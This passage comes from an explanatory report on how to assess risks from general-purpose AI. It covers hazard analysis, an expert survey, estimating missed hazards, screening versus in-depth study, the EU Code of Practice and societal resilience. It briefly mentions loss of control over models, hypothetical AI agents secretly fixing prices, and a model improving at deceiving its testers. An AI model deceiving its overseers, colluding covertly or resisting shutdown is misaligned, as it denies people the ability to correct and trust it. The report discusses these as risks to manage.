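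- affordances, meaning what the system's surroundings allow it to do, such as sending messages to patients
- impact domains, meaning the parts of the world it could affect, such as patients' health.

For each aspect, the assessor looks for hazards that come from the system's strengths as well as its weaknesses. The clinic's assistant might misread a dose because it is bad at reading handwriting. It might also be so good at writing reassuring messages that a patient with chest pain stays at home. The assessor also looks for bottlenecks, where the lack of one aspect prevents a harm. The assistant knows a lot about drugs but can't prescribe them, so if the clinic connects it to the pharmacy's computer, a group of hazards becomes possible at once. Finally, the assessor traces pathways forward from the aspects to possible harms, and backward from a harm, such as many patients getting the wrong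 drug, to the aspects it would require.

This method suits general-purpose AI better than HAZOP does, because it doesn't require a statement of purpose. It can also identify some combined risks, since the assessor considers how aspects interact. But twenty aspects make 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so the assessor still has to choose which combinations to examine.

Wisakanto and colleagues make wide coverage practical by asking for coarse bands instead of precise probabilities. An assessor might put a hazard's annual chance between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000 and record the reasons. The method then combines the bands into a report card for the whole system. This takes much less work than modelling each pathway with curves and simulations, and it may lose little accuracy where past data are scarce. It still leaves out any hazard the assessor failed to find, and Wisakanto and colleagues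 accept that no current method can guarantee safety.

### What 272 experts thought of 24 risks

A broad assessment also needs some idea of how much each risk matters. Saeri and colleagues ran their survey in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. The experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among the five levels of harm, once assuming no new safeguards and once assuming practical, cost-effective ones.

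These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, no new safeguards | Chance with practical safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between AI developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

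Even with practical safeguards, the experts judged five risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%). If the office had taken the top five from the first ranking, it would have missed two of these five.

But the ranking depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe. The scale puts $100 billion of financial loss at the same level as a million deaths, or $100,000 per death. US regulators typically value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which would make a million deaths equivalent to more than $10 trillion, over a hundred times the financial threshold.

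A loss of $100 billion is also less than a thousandth of what the world economy produces in a year, and some experts spread it over the five years. One wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceed "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". Another pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing. Both harms are serious, but most people would not put them in the same category as a pandemic that kills a million.

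The low financial threshold probably raises the ratings of risks with large, widely spread costs, such as fraud, unemployment and environmental damage, relative to risks whose main danger is mass death. This may help explain why environmental harm and unemployment stayed above 10% with practical safeguards, while AI systems pursuing their own goals fell to 9%. Nobody can check this from the ratings, because each expert gave one set of probabilities per risk that combined deaths, financial losses, rights violations and every other kind of harm.

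The top level has no upper limit either, so an expert who expects a $100 billion loss and one who expects human extinction put their points in the same box. A $50 billion loss fits no box, because "severe" stops at $10 billion and "catastrophic" starts at $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues originally started the top level at $10 billion, but raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that each year.

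The order of the top five is also very uncertain, because their average severity scores range only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale and the first three are tied. The estimates also depend on who makes them. Forecasting tournaments that used a much stricter threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates for 2030 of between 0.01% and 0.35%. Some of this gap comes from the stricter threshold, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher probabilities for extreme outcomes than skilled general forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried.

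The chances of the 18 risks that reached 10% can't be combined as if the risks were independent. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) explains that the categories overlap and the scenarios behind them may interact. Suppose a company rushes out a model to beat a rival, regulators fail to stop it, and terrorists use it to make a biological weapon. The same attack could count under competition, governance failure, dangerous capabilities and weapons. If the risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9<sup>18</sup>, or 85%. But if they all overlapped as in this example, the experts' answers would be consistent with an overall chance as low as 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk.

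The overlap weakens the survey as an argument for breadth. Eighteen risks may be a few kinds of event under different names, in which case a detailed study of those events would cover more of the list than it seems to. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely the risks were to occur together, so the survey can't show whether this is the case. The survey is a good reason for the office to take a first look at all 24 risks, but a poor guide to which of them to drop.

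### Do long lists do more harm than good?

If the office divided its 72 months equally among the 1,725 entries in the database, each would get less than a working day. People who favour depth say that such brief assessments produce sentences like "this risk could be significant", which don't help anyone choose a safeguard. Some headings are also too broad to assess quickly. "Weapons and cyberattacks", for example, covers both a government's autonomous weapons programme and a lone criminal with an off-the-shelf AI tool.

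They also worry that a long list makes people feel safe. Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist and say organisations can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how they address each relevant one. But a company could write a paragraph under every heading without making anything safer, and an auditor might reasonably find the result more impressive than a thorough report on two risks.

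Covering many risks would spread effort too thin if every risk got an equal share, but breadth doesn't require equal shares. In the earlier example, two coarse estimates for each of 24 risks would use the office's whole budget of 48, but an even quicker first look would leave some of the budget for detailed work. A day can be enough to spot a risk that deserves more work, but it isn't enough to design a safeguard, so an office that stopped at the first look would have little to offer a regulator.

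A short list can also seem complete when it isn't, and a company that monitors three kinds of risk can easily come to treat them as the only ones. A longer list gives an outsider more to compare with the company's own, but it doesn't show how many risks are still missing. Assessors can estimate that number with a method borrowed from ecology.

### Estimating how many hazards are missing

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, biologists catch some, mark them and put them back. Later they catch a second batch and count the marked ones. If few have marks, the lake must contain many fish that they missed the first time. This method, called capture-recapture, can also estimate how many hazards a system has if two teams examine it independently.

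Suppose Team A finds 30 hazards at the clinic and Team B finds 24, with 12 on both lists. Team B therefore found 12 of Team A's 30, or 40%. If Team B is equally good at finding all the other hazards, its 24 are 40% of the total, so the total is 60. In general,

estimated total = (Team A's hazards × Team B's hazards) ÷ hazards found by both = (30 × 24) ÷ 12 = 60.

Between them the teams have listed 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different hazards. That leaves about 18 that neither team has found.

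With numbers this small, chance can change the estimate a lot. A standard formula gives a 95% range of roughly 42 to 75 for the total, so the teams might have missed almost no hazards or more than 30. The estimate also depends on how strictly a judge decides whether two descriptions refer to the same hazard. Counting 15 matches instead of 12 lowers it to 48, while counting only 10 raises it to 72.

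A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes the teams' successes are independent. But both teams have probably read the same papers and may have started from the same checklist, so they will tend to find the same obvious hazards and overlook the same obscure ones. This increases the overlap, which is the denominator of the fraction, and so lowers the estimate.

Suppose the clinic really has 100 hazards, but neither team has the knowledge to spot 40 of them. The teams work independently on the other 60, with the same results as before. The formula still gives 60, because those 40 hazards don't affect any of its three numbers. The teams would report 18 missing hazards when there were actually 58.

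The published lists of AI risks show the same effect, since some subdomains are on most lists and others on hardly any. Two lists that each cover 8 of the 24 subdomains would share between two and three on average if the subdomains were chosen independently. If they instead share five because both concentrate on popular subjects, the formula gives (8 × 8) ÷ 5, or about 13 subdomains, when the database already has 24.

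The estimate will instead be too high if Team A looks only for misuse and Team B only for accidents, because they will find few of the same hazards. The teams should therefore look for the same kinds of hazards, but with different knowledge and methods. For example, one could use guidewords while the other draws a control diagram.

A third team from outside the field can help check the estimate. Suppose the clinic asks some patients and night-shift nurses to look for hazards, and they find 20. If 14 of these are already among the 42 on the combined list, the list seems to contain 70% of all hazards, which again gives a total of 60. If only 8 are on it, the list seems to contain 40%, and the estimate rises to 105. That would suggest that the first two teams tended to miss the same hazards.

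The estimate of 18 missing hazards for the office is better treated as a rough minimum than as a best guess, provided the two teams searched the same areas. It doesn't account for severity, so all 18 could be minor, or one of them could matter more than the 42 on the list.

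## The case for screening widely and then studying selected risks

The office could combine breadth and depth by spending 12 of its 72 months on a quick look at all 24 risks, half a month each, and the other 60 on the four that look worst. People who favour this staged approach think the two sides are arguing over different stages of the same job, since the office needs breadth when it screens risks and depth when it studies the ones it selects. But the office would drop 20 risks after half a month's work on each, so the success of this approach depends heavily on how it decides which ones to drop.

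### How much of the danger four risks can cover

Suppose the 24 risks are independent and each has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99<sup>24</sup> = 21.4%, and the chance of at least one from any particular four risks is 1 − 0.99<sup>4</sup> = 3.9%. Now suppose four of the risks have a 5% chance each and the other twenty have 0.05% each. The overall chance is almost the same, but nearly all of it comes from the four large risks.

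| | Chance of at least one catastrophe | Chance from the four studied risks | Chance left after perfect safeguards against those four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even: 24 risks at 1% | 21.4% | 3.9% | 18.2% |
| Uneven: 4 at 5%, 20 at 0.05% | 19.4% | 18.5% | 1.0% |

(The columns don't subtract exactly because more than one catastrophe can happen.)

If the danger is spread evenly across the risks, studying four of them leaves most of it in place, whichever four the office picks. If most of the danger comes from four large risks, the office can remove nearly all of it, but only by studying those four. An office that picked four risks at random would have a 46% chance of missing all the large ones.

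The office doesn't know in advance whether a few risks stand far above the rest, and the categories in the survey by Saeri and colleagues overlap too much to settle the question. This is a good reason to screen first. If screening shows that four risks stand far above the rest, the office can concentrate on them, and if none do, it will know that concentrating would be a mistake.

The screening will also make mistakes. If it has an 80% chance of detecting each large risk, it will find all four only 41% of the time (0.8<sup>4</sup>). Missing one would raise the remaining chance of catastrophe in the uneven case from 1.0% to 5.9%.

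### What a quick look is worth

Decision theorists can calculate how much a first look is worth to an assessor. This value of information is the expected result of the best choice the assessor could make with the information, minus the expected result of the best choice without it.

Suppose the office can recommend one safeguard this year. A safeguard against invoice fraud would prevent $10 million of harm. A safeguard against AI agents that secretly fix prices would prevent $30 million if the agents do this and nothing if they don't. The office thinks there is a 20% chance they do, so the second safeguard has an expected benefit of $6 million. Without further information, the office should choose the first.

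A full study would settle whether the agents fix prices. The office would then switch its safeguards to price fixing if they did and keep them on invoice fraud if they didn't, for an expected benefit of (0.2 × $30 million) + (0.8 × $10 million) = $14 million. That is $4 million more than the $10 million it would expect without the study, so a study that costs $3 million would bring an expected net gain of $1 million.

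A quick look costs only $100,000 and gives the right answer 80% of the time. It will raise an alarm (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 32% of the time, and half of those alarms will be genuine. After an alarm, the price-fixing safeguard has an expected benefit of $15 million, so the office should switch to it or pay for the full study.

| Plan | Expected harm prevented | Expected cost of studying | Gain over choosing at once |
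|---|---|---|---|
| Choose at once | $10 million | nothing | nothing |
| Full study | $14 million | $3 million | $1 million |
| Quick look only | $11.6 million | $0.1 million | $1.5 million |
| Quick look, then full study after an alarm | $13.2 million | $1.06 million | $2.14 million |

The staged plan does best because the office pays for the full study only about a third of the time. In exchange, the office accepts a 4% chance that the agents are fixing prices and the quick look misses it.

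The same reasoning can count against studying a familiar risk. If the office is already sure that the fraud safeguard would prevent between $8 million and $12 million of harm, a detailed study of invoice fraud can't change its choice, because even $8 million is more than the $6 million expected from the alternative. The study might still help engineers design the safeguard.

The results of these calculations depend on the starting guess, which was 20% here. If the office had started at 2%, an alarm would have raised the chance to only about 8%, and the full study would not have been worth $3 million. An office that starts out thinking an unfamiliar risk is very unlikely can therefore follow the method correctly and never study that risk closely.

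### A formal model of breadth and depth

*Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma* (Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2020) works out how a person should divide a limited search among many options. In one example, a graduate student wants to find the most promising research topic but can take only a limited number of courses. The student could take one course in each of many topics or several courses in a few.

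In the model, each option has a hidden quality, which is the probability that a sample of it succeeds. The searcher knows how quality is distributed across options but not which options are good. The searcher has a fixed number of samples, called the capacity, and must assign all of them before seeing any results. After seeing the results, the searcher picks the option that looks best.

Suppose every level of quality is equally common and the searcher takes *L* samples from each of *M* options. The expected quality of the option picked at the end is

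1 − [1<sup>*M*</sup> + 2<sup>*M*</sup> + … + (*L* + 1)<sup>*M*</sup>] ÷ [(*L* + 1)<sup>*M*</sup> × (*L* + 2)].

With four samples, trying four options once each gives an expected quality of 0.65, while using all four on one option gives 0.50. Breadth does better here because a single option is on average only average in quality, however well the searcher knows it. With 100 samples, trying 100 options once each gives only 0.67, because about half of them succeed on their single trial and the searcher can't tell which of those is best. Trying two options 50 times each gives 0.66, and trying ten options ten times each gives 0.87.

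A searcher with up to about five samples should try a different option with each one. With more samples, the best number of options is roughly the square root of the number of samples, so a searcher with 100 times as many samples should try only about ten times as many options. When good options are rare, trying a different option with each sample remains best up to about ten samples, and the best number of options then grows somewhat faster than the square root.

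For the office's budget of 48 estimates, the same formula gives 0.75 for 24 risks with two estimates each, 0.83 for eight risks with six each, and 0.78 for four risks with twelve each. The middle plan does better than the other two, which are the ones people usually argue about.

Moreno-Bote and colleagues also let the searcher work in waves, using the results of each wave to choose which options to sample more. The best plan then starts wider than before and narrows to the most promising options, much like screening followed by detailed study. But the gain is modest, because a searcher who follows the square-root rule without feedback does less than 9% worse.

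People given this kind of problem come close to the best policy, according to *Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation*. An assessor might therefore treat risks the same way without thinking about it, which would be wrong in one important respect.

The student needs only one good topic and loses nothing by ignoring the others, but risks add up, and the ones the office ignores can still happen. In the even case above, an office that identified the single largest risk would have dealt with 1 of the 21.4 percentage points. The model also assumes that the searcher knows how common good options are, whereas the office doesn't know whether the danger is spread evenly. Nor can anyone estimate how often a catastrophe happens by sampling it repeatedly.

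The model fits better when the office can recommend only one safeguard, because the office is then looking for a single best option. The model doesn't justify leaving the other risks without any safeguard.

### How the EU's Code of Practice combines the stages

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is the most developed attempt to write a staged approach into rules. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission, which published the final version in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, regulators presume that signatories that follow the Code comply with the AI Act, which gives companies a strong reason to sign.

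The part on safety, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces, applies only to the most advanced models. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. It addresses systemic risk in the narrower sense used in EU law and sets out two ways to identify risks.

Every company must assess four specified risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
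- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

Each company must also look for risks beyond the four specified ones. It lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, using examples that include discrimination, damage to mental health, concentration of power and harm to animals. It then decides which are systemic. For those risks and the four specified ones, the company writes scenarios, models how the harm could come about, tests the AI model, estimates the harm's probability and severity, and continues monitoring after release.

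Some people become emotionally dependent on chatbots. A company has to consider this risk because mental health is among the examples. But EU law counts a risk as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Older and weaker chatbots can make people dependent too, so one company could reasonably decide that the risk fails this test and not assess it further. Another could argue that a newer model's better memory and persuasiveness make the problem much worse, and continue assessing it.

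Both companies would have followed the procedure. The disagreement between depth and breadth is now about what "specific to" means, and the company that would have to pay for a full study decides that. The chairs favoured a narrow meaning. In the statement accompanying the chapter, they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties cover only risks specific to the frontier of capabilities.

Companies also have more freedom in how they judge any extra risk that passes. For the four specified risks, they must define measurable levels of danger based on what the model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. For any other risk, they can use different criteria if such levels are unsuitable. This makes some sense, because capability scores don't measure how dependent people are on a chatbot. But the freedom to choose other criteria also makes it easier for a company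 to find the risk acceptable.

Between full assessments, companies run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as each time training uses a certain amount of computing power. Depending on the results, and on incidents and monitoring after release, they must increase the "breadth and/or depth" of the assessment or repeat the whole process. If a model suddenly got better at deceiving its testers, the company could study loss of control in more detail or look for new harms that deception makes possible.

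The Code also requires open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. This is one of its better safeguards against relying on a fixed list of risks, but companies do the testing as part of analysing a risk they have already identified. A team looking for unexpected hacking skills in a model might notice an unrelated problem, but looking for one is not part of its task.

### How the list of risks changed

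The list went through four versions, which Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, compare.

| Version | Main list | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Six kinds of systemic risk | No separate lower tier |
| Second draft | Systemic risks such as nuclear risks and loss of oversight | "Additional risks for consideration", such as those to infrastructure and fundamental rights |
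| Third draft | Selected systemic risks | The lower tier, renamed as risks for "potential consideration" |
| Final Code | Four specified risks | A required search across five broad types of risk |

The strongest protests came after the third draft, in March 2025. A group of digital rights organisations and researchers, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and Article 19, signed CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025). They objected that companies would no longer have to investigate risks to fundamental rights or from child sexual abuse material, and could choose whether to consider them. Outside evaluators would then test only the risks the companies had selected. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) complained that the draft made fundamental rights optional. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act also wrote to the Commission.

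The joint letter responds to three main arguments from the draft's defenders. They said that many AI companies already used safety frameworks built around a few severe risks, so a similar list would make compliance easier. They also argued that discrimination and similar harms arise more clearly in particular products, such as a hiring tool, than in the underlying model, and that the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

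In response to the first argument, the joint letter says that nearly all the companies' frameworks ignored human rights, so copying them would repeat the omission. It answers the second by saying that the way a company trains a model can cause discrimination in every product built on it. The argument about capabilities is harder to answer because the Act's definition does refer to capabilities. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) says the drafters read the definition too narrowly, because their reading excludes harms that an advanced model causes for reasons other than its advanced capabilities.

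Hugging Face's *EU AI Act*, comments from the company that hosts many openly available AI models, also criticised the risks selected in the first and third drafts. Hugging Face wanted companies to concentrate on more immediate concerns instead of trying to predict the technology years ahead. So some critics objected mainly to the list's omissions, and others to the risks it included.

The final version gave the critics part of what they wanted. Companies must now include fundamental rights in their search for risks, though they can still decide that a particular risk isn't systemic. The Code still treats four risks as systemic automatically and sets stricter criteria for them, so Torchio and Goodger overstate the change when they welcome the final text for no longer distinguishing between systemic risks. They recommend adding discrimination and other rights risks to the list at the next review,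 due by 2027.

### Has any company found a fifth risk?

The public documents give no clear example of a company that searched for and found another systemic risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary for the Code, names the four specified risks as key categories. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes a compliance framework from December 2025 that covers the same four. In its *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), one provider promises to look for other risks as well, but this does not show that it has found any.

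Companies could have found a fifth risk without the public knowing. They have to publish summaries only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove sensitive commercial information. CSET criticises the Code for this. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, receives much fuller reports and is more likely to know whether companies have found anything through the open search.

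The fixed list seems to have had more effect. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* reports that no company's framework fully covered all four risks when the Code came out. For example, Anthropic's main safety policy left out manipulation, and Meta's left out loss of control. Anthropic's compliance framework now includes manipulation. The Code may not be the only reason, but the timing suggests that naming a risk is a more reliable way to widen companies' assessments than asking them to search for risks.

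Whether companies take the search seriously will also depend on enforcement, which has only just begun. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office gained formal powers to demand information, test models, require safeguards, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw a model. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026) says that the Office will try technical discussions first and use these powers if those are not enough.

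The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to 24 August and notes that companies with the most advanced models received extra questions. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, dates them to 1 September and puts the number of companies at more than 30. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, reports that on 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman told reporters that the Act was "fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

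The AI Office also has to balance depth and breadth. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If 5 to 15 companies each submit one model, the unit will have 20 to 60 detailed assessments to check for the four specified risks alone, with fewer than two people for each. The chairs had asked for 100 staff in the Office's AI safety unit.

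Even the specified risks need more checking than their place on the list suggests. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* points out that companies test for biological risk with different methods and baselines and report the results in different formats, so the AI Office can't easily compare them. An official reviewing many such reports has little time to ask why a company screened out another risk.

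### Slow and poorly understood risks

Critics of the staged approach expect screening to drop the wrong risks. Quick screening relies on existing evidence, so it favours risks that have recorded incidents, benchmarks and experts. Suppose junior doctors who rely on AI for diagnosis gradually lose the ability to diagnose without it. No test before release would show this, and there may never be an incident to report. After half a month, an analyst could say little except that the effect might be serious in ten years.

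Some screening rules make this worse. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI defines systemic risk as the potential for more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. Blockport may have confused this with a California law's definition of catastrophic risk. Under such a rule, a system that caused one extra death a week, each in a separate incident, would kill 52 people a year without ever coming close to the threshold.

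The Code's own criteria are less strict. How quickly a risk can develop is one of six features that count towards treating it as systemic, so a slow risk has one fewer feature in its favour. Another of the six is that the harm is difficult to reverse, which is true of many slow harms. The Code also calls for companies to take a precautionary view where data are poor and to consider how quickly people are adopting AI. A company could therefore justify keeping a slow risk on its list, but the Code doesn't require it to.

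Assessors can reduce this bias by recording a range for each risk as well as a best guess. Suppose they are almost certain that one risk has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. A second risk has a nine in ten chance of being negligible and a one in ten chance of being as high as 6%, which averages 0.6%. Ranking by averages would put the first risk ahead, although the office could learn much more by studying the second. Ranking by the top of the range would fill the list with vague fears, because the less anyone knows about a risk, the higher its top figure can go.

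A compromise is to rank most risks by their averages and reserve a share of the effort for some that this ranking rejects. The office could spend 12 months on screening, 48 on its top four risks and the last 12 on six of the rejected ones, at two months each. It could choose some of the six for their wide ranges and others because their harm would build up slowly.

Choosing all six at random would have a different advantage, because it would test the screening. If the office had wrongly rejected two of the 20 risks, a random six would have a 52% chance of including at least one. Finding a mistake would be a good reason to check the others, but finding none would be only mildly reassuring, since this would happen almost half the time even if there were two mistakes.

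The reserve would take three months of study away from each of the top four risks, which is a real loss if the uneven case is correct. A manager would also cut the reserve first when a deadline approaches. The chairs of the Code noticed this problem at the AI Office, where urgent work left nobody responsible for following developments at the frontier. They recommended a separate foresight unit, which could use horizon scanning to suggest new risks to screen.

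Companies that sign the Code must already give the people who manage systemic risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, as the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains. They don't have to reserve any of these resources for risks beyond the four that the Code specifies. The AI Office could ask each company how much it spends on those other risks, and which risks it rejected and why. It can also send companies information about a neglected risk, which they must then take into account when they compile their lists, though they could still reject that risk.

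## The case for preparing without predicting the cause

Depth, breadth and staged screening all depend on someone identifying a risk before it does harm. People who favour resilience think this relies too much on foresight. They want the office to spend less time listing what might bring down a hospital's network and more time finding out whether the hospital could treat patients without it.

### Anticipation and resilience

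In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two ways of dealing with danger. Under anticipation, a central authority predicts dangers and tries to prevent them. Resilience is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest". *Resilience vs. Anticipation* (2007) quotes this definition along with Wildavsky's examples from medicine, in which banning the sale of a drug is anticipation and an innovative drug industry is a source of resilience.

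The choice depends on how well people can predict a danger and how well they know what to do about it. Wildavsky preferred anticipation only when people can do both well, according to Short's (1990) review, *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*. For example, criminals will attack software with published flaws, and engineers know that installing the patch stops them. But nobody can predict what will cause the next long power cut, so a hospital does better to buy a generator than to guess the cause.

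Wildavsky argued that prevention based on poor knowledge can do more harm than good. A drug can cure some patients and injure others, so banning it to prevent injuries also denies patients the cure. He also thought that a system stays stable only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail, because lessons from small failures help it handle new dangers.

Short thinks Wildavsky took this too far. The people who suffer from the errors are often not the people who profit from the trials. Governments also had to anticipate disease to set up the public health monitoring that makes a quick response possible. The evidence is also thin. Boin, Comfort and Demchak (2010), in *The Rise of Resilience*, write that Wildavsky's book won much praise but never inspired much empirical work.

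### One plan for many emergencies

Emergency planners already put part of this idea into practice. An all-hazards plan covers the tasks common to most emergencies, such as warning the public, moving patients and restoring power, and adds short instructions specific to each hazard. A city that planned six tasks separately for ten kinds of emergency would need 60 plans, but an all-hazards approach would need only six plans and ten short supplements. Most of the six plans would also be useful in an eleventh kind of emergency that nobody expected.

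Boin and colleagues divide disaster management into prevention, preparation, response and recovery. How quickly people can respond depends heavily on the training, resources and working relationships they built up beforehand. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded New Orleans in 2005, had been predicted, but the authorities still couldn't cope with it.

New Orleans's recovery from Hurricane Katrina included a $14.5 billion flood control system. An essay on AI risk management from the Knight First Amendment Institute, a research centre at Columbia University, criticises the emphasis on the broken levee. Weak public services and other crumbling infrastructure also contributed to the nearly 1,400 deaths. New Orleans needed better levees, but they will not protect the city from a heatwave or a cyberattack.

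Planners can also go wrong by preparing each service separately. Bengio and colleagues recount that New York's airports reopened fairly quickly after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline staff from getting to work.

### Choosing without a forecast

An office with limited money still has to choose which general capacities to pay for. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it can't do this by estimating the probability of each AI disaster. AI risk has neither the accident records a car insurer uses nor the rules from which a poker player calculates odds. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that remain helpful, or at least harmless, if their main assumptions turn out to be wrong.

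Robust decision making is a method for finding such policies. RAND (2003), an American research organisation, proposed an early version for decisions whose effects might last 25, 50 or 100 years. The usual approach is to predict the future and choose the plan that best suits the prediction. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) warns that this leads to gridlock when people disagree about the prediction and to overconfidence when they agree.

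RAND's *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* describes a cycle of four steps. Decision-makers first set out their goals, options and what they are unsure about. Analysts then use a computer to work out how each option would perform in hundreds or thousands of possible futures. Next, they look for the conditions under which each option fails. Finally, the decision-makers compare the options, and they may improve one and test it again.

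Suppose the office can recommend one of two equally expensive programmes for the country's hospitals. Malware detectors would prevent 80% of the harm from AI-written malware but do nothing about other problems. Offline backups and practice at running wards on paper would prevent 40% of the harm from malware, faulty updates to AI software, and outages at the companies that supply that software. The table shows the annual harm in three possible futures.

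| Possible future | Malware | Faulty updates | Supplier outages | Detectors prevent | Backups prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals get much better tools | $30 million | $5 million | $5 million | $24 million | $16 million |
| Developers rush their updates | $10 million | $20 million | $10 million | $8 million | $16 million |
| Most hospitals rely on one supplier | $10 million | $5 million | $45 million | $8 million | $24 million |

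If the office gives the first future a 70% chance and the others 15% each, it should buy the detectors, which prevent $19.2 million of harm on average, compared with $17.2 million for the backups. But the backups do better on average if the first future's chance is below 60%, with the rest still split evenly, and few offices could tell a 70% chance from a 55% one. The detectors could also prevent as much as $16 million less harm than the backups, while the backups could fall short of the detectors by at most $8 million, so the backups are the more robust choice.

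If the analysts tested many more futures, they would find that the detectors do better whenever malware causes more than half of the harm, because the backups are half as effective as the detectors against malware (40% ÷ 80%). A measure against a single pathway is better when that pathway causes most of the harm and the measure is much more effective against it than a general measure would be. A general measure is better when the harm has many causes or nobody knows which will cause the most.

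Backups also help after fires and floods. If these cause another $10 million of harm a year, the backups prevent $4 million more in every future. The detectors are then the better choice only if the first future is more than 80% likely. An office allowed to count only harm from AI would leave out this benefit and tend to buy too few general measures.

### Adapting society to AI

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi et al., 2024) applies this thinking to AI. It distinguishes measures that change what AI can do or who can get it, such as filters on a model's answers, from adaptation, which reduces the harm from AI already in use. Climate policy has a similar division between cutting emissions and preparing for a warmer world. The OECD estimates that 27% of climate finance goes to adaptation.

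The main argument is that AI becomes harder to control as it gets cheaper. Training GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, cost at least $4.6 million in computing. Two years later, another company offered to match its performance for a tenth of the price. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3. Safeguards can also fail, and they block useful as well as harmful work. A filter that stops a terrorist from learning about viruses may also stop a medical student.

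Society can adapt at three points. Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails to an arms manufacturer's staff in order to steal sensitive files. The company can make its staff's contact details harder to find (avoidance), let fewer people open the files (defence), and keep false documents on its servers to mislead whoever buys the stolen ones (remedy). These measures are fairly specific, since false documents help only against theft, but others apply to many more kinds of harm.

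Incident reporting can reveal problems that nobody was looking for. A hospital whose AI assistant leaves out a patient's allergies may treat the error as a fluke, but an agency that receives twelve such reports will see a pattern. Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice have agreed to report serious incidents to the AI Office. Reports will still miss harms in which AI played an indirect part, because people may not realise it was involved. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the public AI Incident Database has a different bias, because it relies on what journalists choose to cover.

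The ability to withdraw a model also helps against many kinds of harm, as long as its developer controls every copy. Nobody can recall a stolen model or an open-weight one, which anyone can download and run. Bernardi and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, which gives society more time to adapt. Withdrawal also depends on users having backups, since a regulator will hesitate to switch off a model that hospitals can't work without.

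With layered safeguards, an attack that gets past one barrier still has to get past the next. If three filters each miss 10% of attacks independently, only 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But if the filters all rely on the same language model, and 2% of attacks can fool that model, at least 2% will get through, which is at least 20 times as many. Short similarly argues that Wildavsky's case for backup systems works only if the backups don't fail together.

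Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence of how well most of these measures work against harm from AI, although research on disasters, climate and health suggests that similar measures reduce damage and speed up recovery. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose measuring how prepared a country is by assessing its vulnerability (such as its reliance on digital services), its ability to cope with a shock (such as its medical stockpiles) and its longer-term ability to adapt (such as its supply of future cybersecurity staff). When they tried the framework on Australia, the results suggested improvements to stockpiles and government cybersecurity, but they had no standard for how much resilience is enough.

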